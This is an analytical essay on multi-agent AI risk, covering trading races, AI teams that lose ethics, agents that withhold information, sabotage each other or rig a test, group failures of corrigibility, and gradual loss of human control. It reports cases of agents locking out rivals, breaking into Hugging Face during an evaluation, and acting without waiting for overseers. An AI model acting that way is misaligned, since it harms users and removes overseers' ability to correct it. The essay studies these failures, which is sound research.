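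Trading firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share opportunities worth $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $3 million a year. If only one firm buys the faster connection, it gets the full $10 million.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A buys speed** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm earns $2 million more by buying a faster connection, whether or not the other does. When both buy one, they split the opportunities equally, as before, but have together spent $6 million on connections.

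Anagnou and Salge argue that no slower equilibrium can last because firms can't punish each other for being fast. This is slightly too strong, because in a repeated game B could respond to A's faster connection by buying one too. A would then gain $2 million once and lose $3 million every year after that. The prospect of that loss could be enough to keep both firms slow, much as the threat of a price war can keep prices high.

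Outsiders are harder to deter. A third firm that buys speed earns $7 million in the first year. Even after A and B catch up, it earns about $0.3 million a year, compared with nothing if it had stayed out. A and B can therefore keep the market slow only if nobody else can enter.

### Why the rules get the blame

Budish and colleagues blame the race on continuous trading, under which a lead of a millionth of a second counts as much as a lead of an hour. They propose replacing it with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price.

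This would make small speed advantages nearly worthless. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a firm that is one millisecond faster benefits only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, about 1% of the time. Otherwise, its rivals also see the news before the auction, and the firm with the outdated offer has time to cancel it. If several firms still want to buy at the old price, they have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price up to its new value.

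In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also predicted that batching would give markets more standing offers and make small flash crashes less likely. They had not observed either effect.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) later estimated what the race costs. Ordinary market data show only who won a race, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains, so the study used 2.2 billion messages sent between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

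They estimate that races add about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that market designs that eliminate races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. Worldwide, about $5 billion a year is at stake in shares alone. That figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and it measures what firms stand to win, not what they spend trying to win it. Budish has an interest in the result because he helped devise the proposed remedy. Defenders of fast trading argue that it makes markets more efficient and lets investors buy and sell more easily, so a fair comparison would count those benefits too.

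The race does well on the checklist, although nobody can rerun a real market from scratch. Anagnou and Salge report that every continuous market develops such a race. If a firm drops out, the others still have reason to continue, and a replacement would face the same incentives.

### Traders that learn and traders that share a model

Some newer trading programs learn their own strategies. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated programs that had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error, like Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs. They learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and made higher profits, without communicating or being told to collude.

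Dou and colleagues found two reasons for this. When there was little random trading by others, the programs held back because aggressive trades set off retaliation. When there was a lot of it, they held back because of a shared flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the programs stopped trying such trades. Only the first mechanism depends on the programs reacting to each other, but both have much the same effect on the market.

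In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and worsen a crisis by reacting to it in the same way. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the market's ability to absorb the sell order in the flash crash to the different responses of six groups of traders. Some groups held contracts for seconds and others for days. If most of the traders had run on one model, fewer might have been willing to buy when the rest were selling. This is an inference, since nobody has seen a major market run this way.

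### Would agents that understand the market do better?

The selling program could measure trading volume but could not detect what was happening to the market. A general agent with the same task could have realised that its sales were driving down the price its own principal received. It could then have slowed its selling without asking anyone, or telephoned the fund manager, since the fall lasted 13 minutes. To the extent that the crash resulted from a badly chosen instruction, it is therefore weak evidence about faithful general agents.

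Understanding would have helped the fast traders less. Suppose an agent holds 300 contracts in a falling market and correctly predicts that other agents are about to sell. That prediction gives it even more reason to sell first. All the agents might prefer that everyone wait, but none can count on the others to do so, and they can't consult their principals in 14 seconds. If the exchange pauses trading, everyone gets the same chance to reconsider.

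The speed race is better evidence, because the narrowness of the programs doesn't explain it. The people who decided to buy the cables and microwave links could understand the market as a whole, and could even read a paper explaining why the race was wasteful. A faithful agent advising a trading firm could give the same explanation, but would still have to recommend the faster connection unless it could arrange for every firm to stop.

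General agents might make such an arrangement easier to negotiate, for example by drafting a joint request for batch auctions. But some firms may not want the arrangement. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses, and a firm that usually wins could be worse off after the change. Other firms might join the market later without having agreed to the arrangement.

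As in automated trading, AI agents have an incentive to be faster than their rivals wherever the first to act wins. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, customers' agents favoured the first offer they received. But most markets for AI agents won't reward a lead of a few millionths of a second, and today's language models are far too slow to compete for one.

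## Do well-trained agents stay faithful when they work in groups?

A language model's behavior depends partly on the messages it has just read, so other agents may change how faithfully it serves its principal. The reduction claim assumes faithful agents, so if working in groups makes agents less faithful, the claim may not apply to them, even if each would pass every test alone.

### A consultancy and a software team

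In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams running the same model. The agents in a team shared one goal, so conflict between principals could not explain any difference between teams and single agents.

Ten of the twelve tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. Each began with a client's request for a proposal, based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, for instance over discriminatory lending. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the proposal. The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved each other's code. In one, the team had to recommend 50 news articles that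 would attract many views, from a collection in which fake news tended to attract more views. In the other, it had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7. For the business score, they used criteria from consulting competitions, such as originality and value to the client. For the ethics score, they used principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as those on discrimination and privacy. In the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code and counted either views and fake articles or costs and missed sepsis cases, depending on the task. They then converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

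With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minority communities. The single agent refused to target them and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed looking for borrowers in low-income areas and steering them into repeated refinancing, with paperwork to satisfy regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

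Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal received the top ethics score. But when the researchers left out all refusals, the gap in the consultancy tasks only shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. They also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much raters would have agreed.

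An agent with a lower ethics score isn't necessarily less faithful. The bank asked for profit, so by Christiano's definition the team may have served it better than the agent that refused, even though the team lost a restraint that protected borrowers.

The news task is better evidence about faithfulness, because the client itself wanted less than 5% misinformation. In one run, a team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but its code ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. As a result, 88% of the articles it recommended were fake. A single agent's system also exceeded the limit, at 20%.

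### Why did the teams do worse?

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. One was that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering the ethics of the whole plan. The other was that agents didn't correct each other. In the consultancy, some ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's method that maximised misinformation.

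These explanations are plausible, but transcripts can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also generated 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found that structure made little difference. This is a little surprising if narrow roles are a main cause.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tests the influence of colleagues' messages more directly. Agents exchanged maintenance and test reports, then configured software under a rule to leave audit logging on. They turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The researchers then used a method to identify the messages responsible, removed them and asked the agents to decide again. In the 485 cases they retested, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%. Removing the same number of messages chosen by a simpler ranking lowered it to 49%. In another task,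 agents had to confirm that an independent desk had checked a request before they approved it. They broke that rule in none of 1,800 decisions.

In Shen and colleagues' study, teams had lower ethics scores than single agents, and the size of the gap also depended on the model, as the table shows.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
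| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on two kinds of task. On the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Teams running GPT-4.1 mostly scored about as low on ethics as single agents. Working in a team therefore doesn't always make a model behave worse, and better training of individual models can help a lot.

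### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) examined a simpler form of teamwork. Ten agents running the same model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory listed who held what, and agents kept a copy of any piece they sent, so they lost nothing by helping. Every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. If every agent promptly requested the pieces it needed, answered requests and submitted its tasks, the group would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

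OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of this total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program sent all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested they were unwilling. When a program answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for information and submit their work, so a low score suggested they were unable.

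| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

By this test, o3 could do the work but wouldn't share information. Its recorded thoughts support this, as about 39% of them mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a figure it held "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

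The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. In the normal game it answered about 95% of requests, and almost none of its thoughts mentioned withholding. Yet automating the requests, which should have made the game easier, cut its score from 50% to 17%. With automatic requests it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, which looks more like a lack of skill. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many messages.

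A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. A faithful agent shouldn't have needed the bonus, because its instructions already gave it a reason to share. But the bonus may also have reminded agents to answer. Spelling out the best procedure without offering a bonus raised o3's output to 63.

The study covered eight models, none newer than GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic ran a related test on later ones. Four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents may have been willing to share what they knew, since groups of people also tend to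 dwell on what everyone already knows.

### When agents make the same choice

Anthropic observed several cases of agents making the same choices, including the shared programming project in which 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half wrote either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

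Being alike doesn't make these agents less faithful, but it changes how their mistakes add up. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of misreading an instruction. On average, 1.5 will misread it. If their mistakes are independent, all 30 will almost never misread it at once. If they always decide alike, all 30 will misread it 5% of the time, leaving none to notice the problem. This is a reason to have a different model check their work, and Anderson recommends one from a different family.

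Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will often run on different companies' models. The experiments may therefore overstate the problem for a market with many suppliers. They seem more relevant to a company that runs hundreds of copies of one model.

### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched how the agents adjusted over four hours.

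With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out and disguised their own programs. Most episodes with the older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent forcibly shutting the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of the truces across models, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

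The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent had already won by force before it reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concluded that its more capable models weren't strictly better at avoiding conflict, partly because they could take forceful action faster.

The sabotage is hard to call faithful, because someone who asks for a program in Go, one of the three languages, presumably doesn't want their agent to attack a colleague's agent. The instructions conflicted, but the people who gave them might have settled the matter quickly if an agent had told them.

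A truce between agents can also fail a user. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over whose version performed best. The agent assigned to the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two gave up what their users had asked for. Unless those agents checked with their users first, a user with a good reason for wanting Go lost out without having a say.

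Agents with separate businesses also seem to respond to misconduct with misconduct of their own. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li and Acquisti, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena with 13 models. Its main classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Shared circumstances could explain some of this increase, since misaligned emails were also more common when stocks were low.

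### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

In their model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a human overseer to decide, or switch itself off. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when all other agents are off. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to wait, and if no equilibrium gives an agent a reason to prefer acting or switching off. (The definition covers only equilibria without randomising.)

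The overseer knows what each action is worth but makes mistakes, approving a single action of value u with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

The overseer makes more mistakes when β is higher. With β = 1, the overseer approves an action worth 1 only about 73% of the time, so waiting protects against harmful actions but risks losing good ones. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). This range narrows as σ shrinks, so an agent that is more certain of its estimate is less inclined to wait.

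Suppose two agents each manage an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = β = 1. Since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, either agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives each agent's estimate of the result, with agent 1's first.

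| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 avoids this risk by launching, and it also does slightly better by launching if agent 2 waits. Given that agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, although by their own estimates both would do better if they both waited.

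These agents have one overseer and share one true payoff, so a conflict between principals can't explain the result. They disagree about facts, and the model doesn't let them talk or learn from each other, whereas real agents could compare sales forecasts first. The problem also disappears if the manager never makes mistakes, or if running both campaigns is worth exactly the sum of running each alone. But the second exception is fragile, because if running both earned an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect to add 0.55 once the other had launched, and would no longer wait.

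A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes agents defer only when they expect to gain by it. An agent trained to accept correction even when it thought the overseer was wrong wouldn't launch early to get around the manager, so the theorem doesn't apply to every kind of corrigibility.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example in which the principals are two countries whose AI systems detect a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because each system may act just because it expects the other to. Under the paper's definition, the second equilibrium is enough to make the group incorrigible.

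### Were the agents faithful to begin with?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue". This is weak evidence about faithful agents. As Anderson points out, these agents probably wouldn't have found each other's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

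The other experiments have a milder version of the same problem, since none shows that its agents were fully faithful before they interacted. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), another study of cooperative teams, starts with models their developers had already trained for alignment, but such training doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In Shen and colleagues' study, even the single agent in the news example exceeded the client's limit on misinformation. And o3 may have been willing to withhold information even before another agent asked for any.

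Opus 4.5, a newer model, nearly removed the gap between teams and single agents on two kinds of task, which suggests that much of the gap came from flaws in the individual model. The gap that remained on the news task could come from teamwork or from a flaw that Opus 4.5 still had.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a single agent the team's subtasks one at a time, without colleagues or a view of the whole project. If the agent also forgot the client's limit on misinformation, dividing the work would be enough to cause the failure. If it remembered the limit when working alone but dropped it after reading colleagues' messages, the case for a group effect would be much stronger.

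## Can competition among faithful agents take control away from people?

If a bank's AI consultants propose steering poor borrowers into repeated refinancing, the bank can still say no. In Andrew Critch's story of the Production Web, companies gradually give up the chance to refuse proposals like this, because those that stop to read every proposal fall behind competitors that don't.

### From automated managers to idle boards

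The main version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry.
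3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with each other. Once robots can build almost anything, these firms need no supplies from outside their network, and they replace most of their remaining workers.
4. Banks can't keep up, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they relied on.
5. Board members can't tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove any harm in court.
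6. The firms no longer need to please anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In another version, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch credits several forerunners, including the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. In 2016 he used the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually disregards their values. Critch added the idea of an agent-agnostic process.

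He described a further step in the discussion below the story, after Paul Christiano questioned it. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The directors then notice that these meetings slow the company down, and tell the chief executive to stop holding them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they answer that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

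Ana and Ben faced the same dilemma over buying a stronger model. The chief executive can be faithful throughout, because the board itself gives the order.

### Why would a faithful firm stop serving its shareholders?

Christiano accepted that competition would make firms automate, produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earn. He didn't see why the owners would lose the proceeds. A faithful firm could join the same network, work as fast as its rivals and still hold everything it earned for its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want oxygen, and their agents would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories. He asked Critch at which decision a faithful chief executive would stop benefiting its owners, and why it wouldn't first explain the problem to the board.

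In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training for productive business practices. One can therefore object that an agent with such objectives isn't trying to do what its shareholders want.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the board cares about. About 90% is left after 1,000 decisions, and only about 37% after 10,000. The board could correct this drift if it met its chief executive every 1,000 decisions, but not if it had given up meetings.

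Christiano calls a manager "a paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. An agent is also misaligned if you can keep your property only by checking on the agent so often that it can't act quickly.

I think Christiano is right about deliberate drift, but his definition allows a faithful agent to make mistakes. Losses multiply as in Critch's example only if nobody corrects them. A faithful agent would look for its mistakes and fix them, so check-ins matter most for the mistakes it can't detect by itself.

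Another participant suggested that the two had different kinds of check-in in mind. A system that a small team can correct in a couple of days was only slightly misaligned, and competition makes the delay too long to accept. If correcting the system takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned to begin with.

Firms may have reasons to keep people in charge even under competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research by Athey and colleagues (2020), who found that an organisation can do best by leaving decision authority with a person. But the 2026 paper also warns that people's capacity to check AI work is declining and that AI increasingly monitors AI. A board could therefore continue to meet but no longer be able to exercise its authority effectively.

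### What does it cost to spend a little more?

Christiano used an example to answer the objection that firms which spend anything on people will eventually lose out to firms that reinvest everything. If other people save 99% of their returns and you save 95%, he estimated, your share of the economy will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of returns saved. When the economy has grown by a factor G, someone who saves a share s while others save S keeps this fraction of their original share:

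$$G^{\,s/S-1}$$

With G = 10,000, s = 0.95 and S = 0.99, the result is about 0.69. You would own a smaller share of the world but be about 6,900 times as rich as before.

| Share of returns you save | Growth of your wealth | Fraction of your original share left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | 1,100-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Selection for saving is therefore slow when human needs take up only a few per cent of returns. Christiano thought that safety and today's quality of life would cost about that much in a fast-growing economy. He also noted that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that seizures in war have an even larger effect.

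A related passage by Christiano came up in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In his example, unfaithful AI holds 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it in gaining future influence, while people hold 99% and invest only a tenth of their share. The AI would end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers.

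The savings example assumes that everyone earns the same return, but Critch worried about speed. Suppose a firm that waits for its board grows only two-thirds as fast as its rivals. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has less than 5% of its original share. Christiano answers that a faithful agent could skip the meetings, grow at full speed and still work for its owners. So the size of the disadvantage depends on how far owners can trust an agent they no longer supervise.

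Critch thought that copying would speed the process up. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture within one of them starts to put efficiency first, but too subtly for leaders to negotiate a ban. The subculture makes its host richer and more threatening, so the other culture copies it. The two efficient subcultures then cooperate with each other and eventually overwhelm their hosts.

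Christiano asked why those parts would cooperate. An American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese rivals would lose out to an American competitor that sold it, and selling it is also better for America. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but that would still make money for their owners. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena also served the sellers' own profits, so neither case shows firms cooperating against their own shareholders.

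Politics could also change the result in either direction. A majority can tax fast savers, but a group whose share has shrunk may be unable to defend its property. Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that honest AI advisers would warn governments before that happened.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions such as economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could remove this dependence even if no AI seeks power.

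In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions, so people lose their wages and their influence. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and also provides companionship. Customs that left people unable to work used to die out because societies needed workers, but that pressure weakens once machines do the work. The state needs fewer taxpayers and officials, and its AI-run security forces could contain a revolt.

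These changes can reinforce each other. People without wages have less political influence, and a state that doesn't depend on them has less reason to protect their incomes. If people also come to see handing decisions to AI as sensible or even admirable, both changes speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, treats this as the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

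### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear, but points out that the income would then go to the people who own the machines, and their AI can invest it for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people, unless the AI is misaligned.

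Davidson also asks how the process would take control from the leaders of the few governments and AI companies that would dominate, since their truthful assistants would tell them what was coming. He guesses that a scenario where all humans lose control even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is little comfort to people who own nothing. A reader of Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) notes that only 7% of US income tax returns include rental income, and that most people who receive it couldn't live on it alone. Trammell and Ho warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that people with little savings could be left unable to support themselves. Even if every agent in such an economy were faithful, most people might have no agent with money to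 spend.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and later British monarchs gave way with those examples in mind.

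Kulveit also questioned the assumption that buyers' money would keep culture serving their interests, since culture helps determine what buyers want. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI that produces the culture. But the owner of a company that makes addictive videos may want only profit, and a faithful agent would then make the videos more addictive.

The dispute depends partly on who the principal is. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. It could then faithfully keep a department running while officials approve whatever it drafts. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice and change its goals. Perhaps they would, but each might find it easier to approve one more draft than to challenge a system the whole department relies on.

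Principals may also knowingly accept a bad long-term deal. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined someone choosing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases with their domain. If enough people accept such terms, others may have to do the same to keep up. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that an AI which satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack. If they would rather not hear that their beliefs are mistaken, it may not tell them.

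Davidson tried to build the strongest case that people could lose control even with alignment solved, and arrived at a similar scenario. In it, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad, and eventually nobody gets a warning. He found this coherent but not very likely, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

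### Models of single steps

Economists and AI researchers have begun to model parts of this process. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that, in its model, firms automate more than would be best for them jointly, even when they can all see that layoffs reduce their customers' income.

To see why, suppose each of ten firms can automate one job and save $30,000 a year. The laid-off worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms $40,000 in lost profit, or $4,000 each. A firm that automates alone gains $26,000, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. If all ten automate, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000, so even the owners end up worse off. As in the race for speed among trading firms, understanding the problem doesn't remove each firm's incentive to automate.

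The change could also be sudden. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines reduce their human share gradually as AI improves. But if every firm is already either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms at once. This concerns jobs, not ownership, so it doesn't refute Christiano's arithmetic, but it does mean workers could have much less time to react than shareholders.

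*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition between AIs raises people's share for as long as the AIs need their cooperation, since each AI has to offer them good terms. Once AIs stop needing that cooperation, its value falls to zero however many of them compete. AIs that care about people don't fully solve the problem, because each would rather another AI gave. In the model, an AI gives people something only if every AI that cares more about them has already given all it has. However, the AIs in the model control resources of their own, so they are not faithful agents managing a principal's money.

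*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes that the AI controllers running firms are unfaithful and divert some of the firms' AI capacity to a reward of their own. Diversion reduces output, but it also reduces the wages that firms pay, so owners who look only at profit miss part of the damage. A controller that serves more firms takes more of these wage savings into account, so relying on a few large suppliers could make the problem worse.

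There is less evidence about how people would respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries differ too, so a process that finishes in one might stall in another. Resistance can fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Still, a forecast that leaves out resistance probably overstates how smoothly people would lose control.

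### Which steps need unfaithful agents?

| Step | Could faithful agents bring it about? |
| --- | --- |
| Firms replace managers and workers | Yes, if each owner gains by it |
| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Yes, if they offer each other the best terms |
| Boards give up check-ins | Yes, if boards order it to keep up with rivals |
| People without capital lose income and influence | Yes, if no agent with money or power works for them |
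| Firms stop benefiting their own shareholders | Only through mistakes, harmful races or short-sighted instructions |
| Firms destroy what everyone needs to live | Very hard to explain without unfaithful agents or serious errors |

The loss of check-ins is probably the most worrying step, because it can happen even when every agent is faithful, and it makes an unfaithful agent harder to detect. Suppose a faithful AI chief executive tells its board that it can build a faster successor, with a 90% chance that the successor will be faithful too. The board would refuse if the company had no competitors, but it agrees because rivals are accepting similar offers. If each faithful successor makes the same offer and the board accepts five times in all, the chance that the company still has a faithful chief executive is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

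## Do these results reduce to conflict among the principals?

A board that accepts a less trustworthy successor because its rivals are doing so is competing with them, so a defender of the reduction claim could attribute the outcome to human rivalry. But all the boards might prefer that none of them accept such a successor. Whether this case supports the claim depends on what "reduce" means.

### Three meanings of "reduce"

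"Reduce" might mean that markets and conventions consist only of people, agents, the things they use and what they do, which few people in this debate would dispute. Hammond and colleagues think that groups of agents could develop goals no member has, but they also write that a group's goals supervene on its members' goals, meaning that the group's goals can't change unless the members' goals do. Taken literally, that leaves out the surroundings. When the city opened the shortcut between A and B, the traffic settled into a new pattern, although no driver's goals had changed.

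People can agree about what a group consists of and still disagree about how to explain what it does. A termite colony consists only of termites, but Hammond and colleagues point out that the goal of building a mound can predict the colony's behaviour well even if that goal makes no sense for a single termite.

A stronger claim is that clashing human aims explain the bad results. Philosophers of social science have long argued about a related doctrine, methodological individualism, which holds that social events should be explained by what individuals do and why. The doctrine is hard to defend unless explanations may also mention the rules and relationships that connect the individuals, in which case it is easy to accept. But even a complete explanation in terms of individuals need not involve a conflict. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), for instance, traces population-level effects such as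 shared conventions and collective biases to local interactions between agents. In the naming game, nobody's aims clash, and M wins largely because of how each agent responds to two failed matches.

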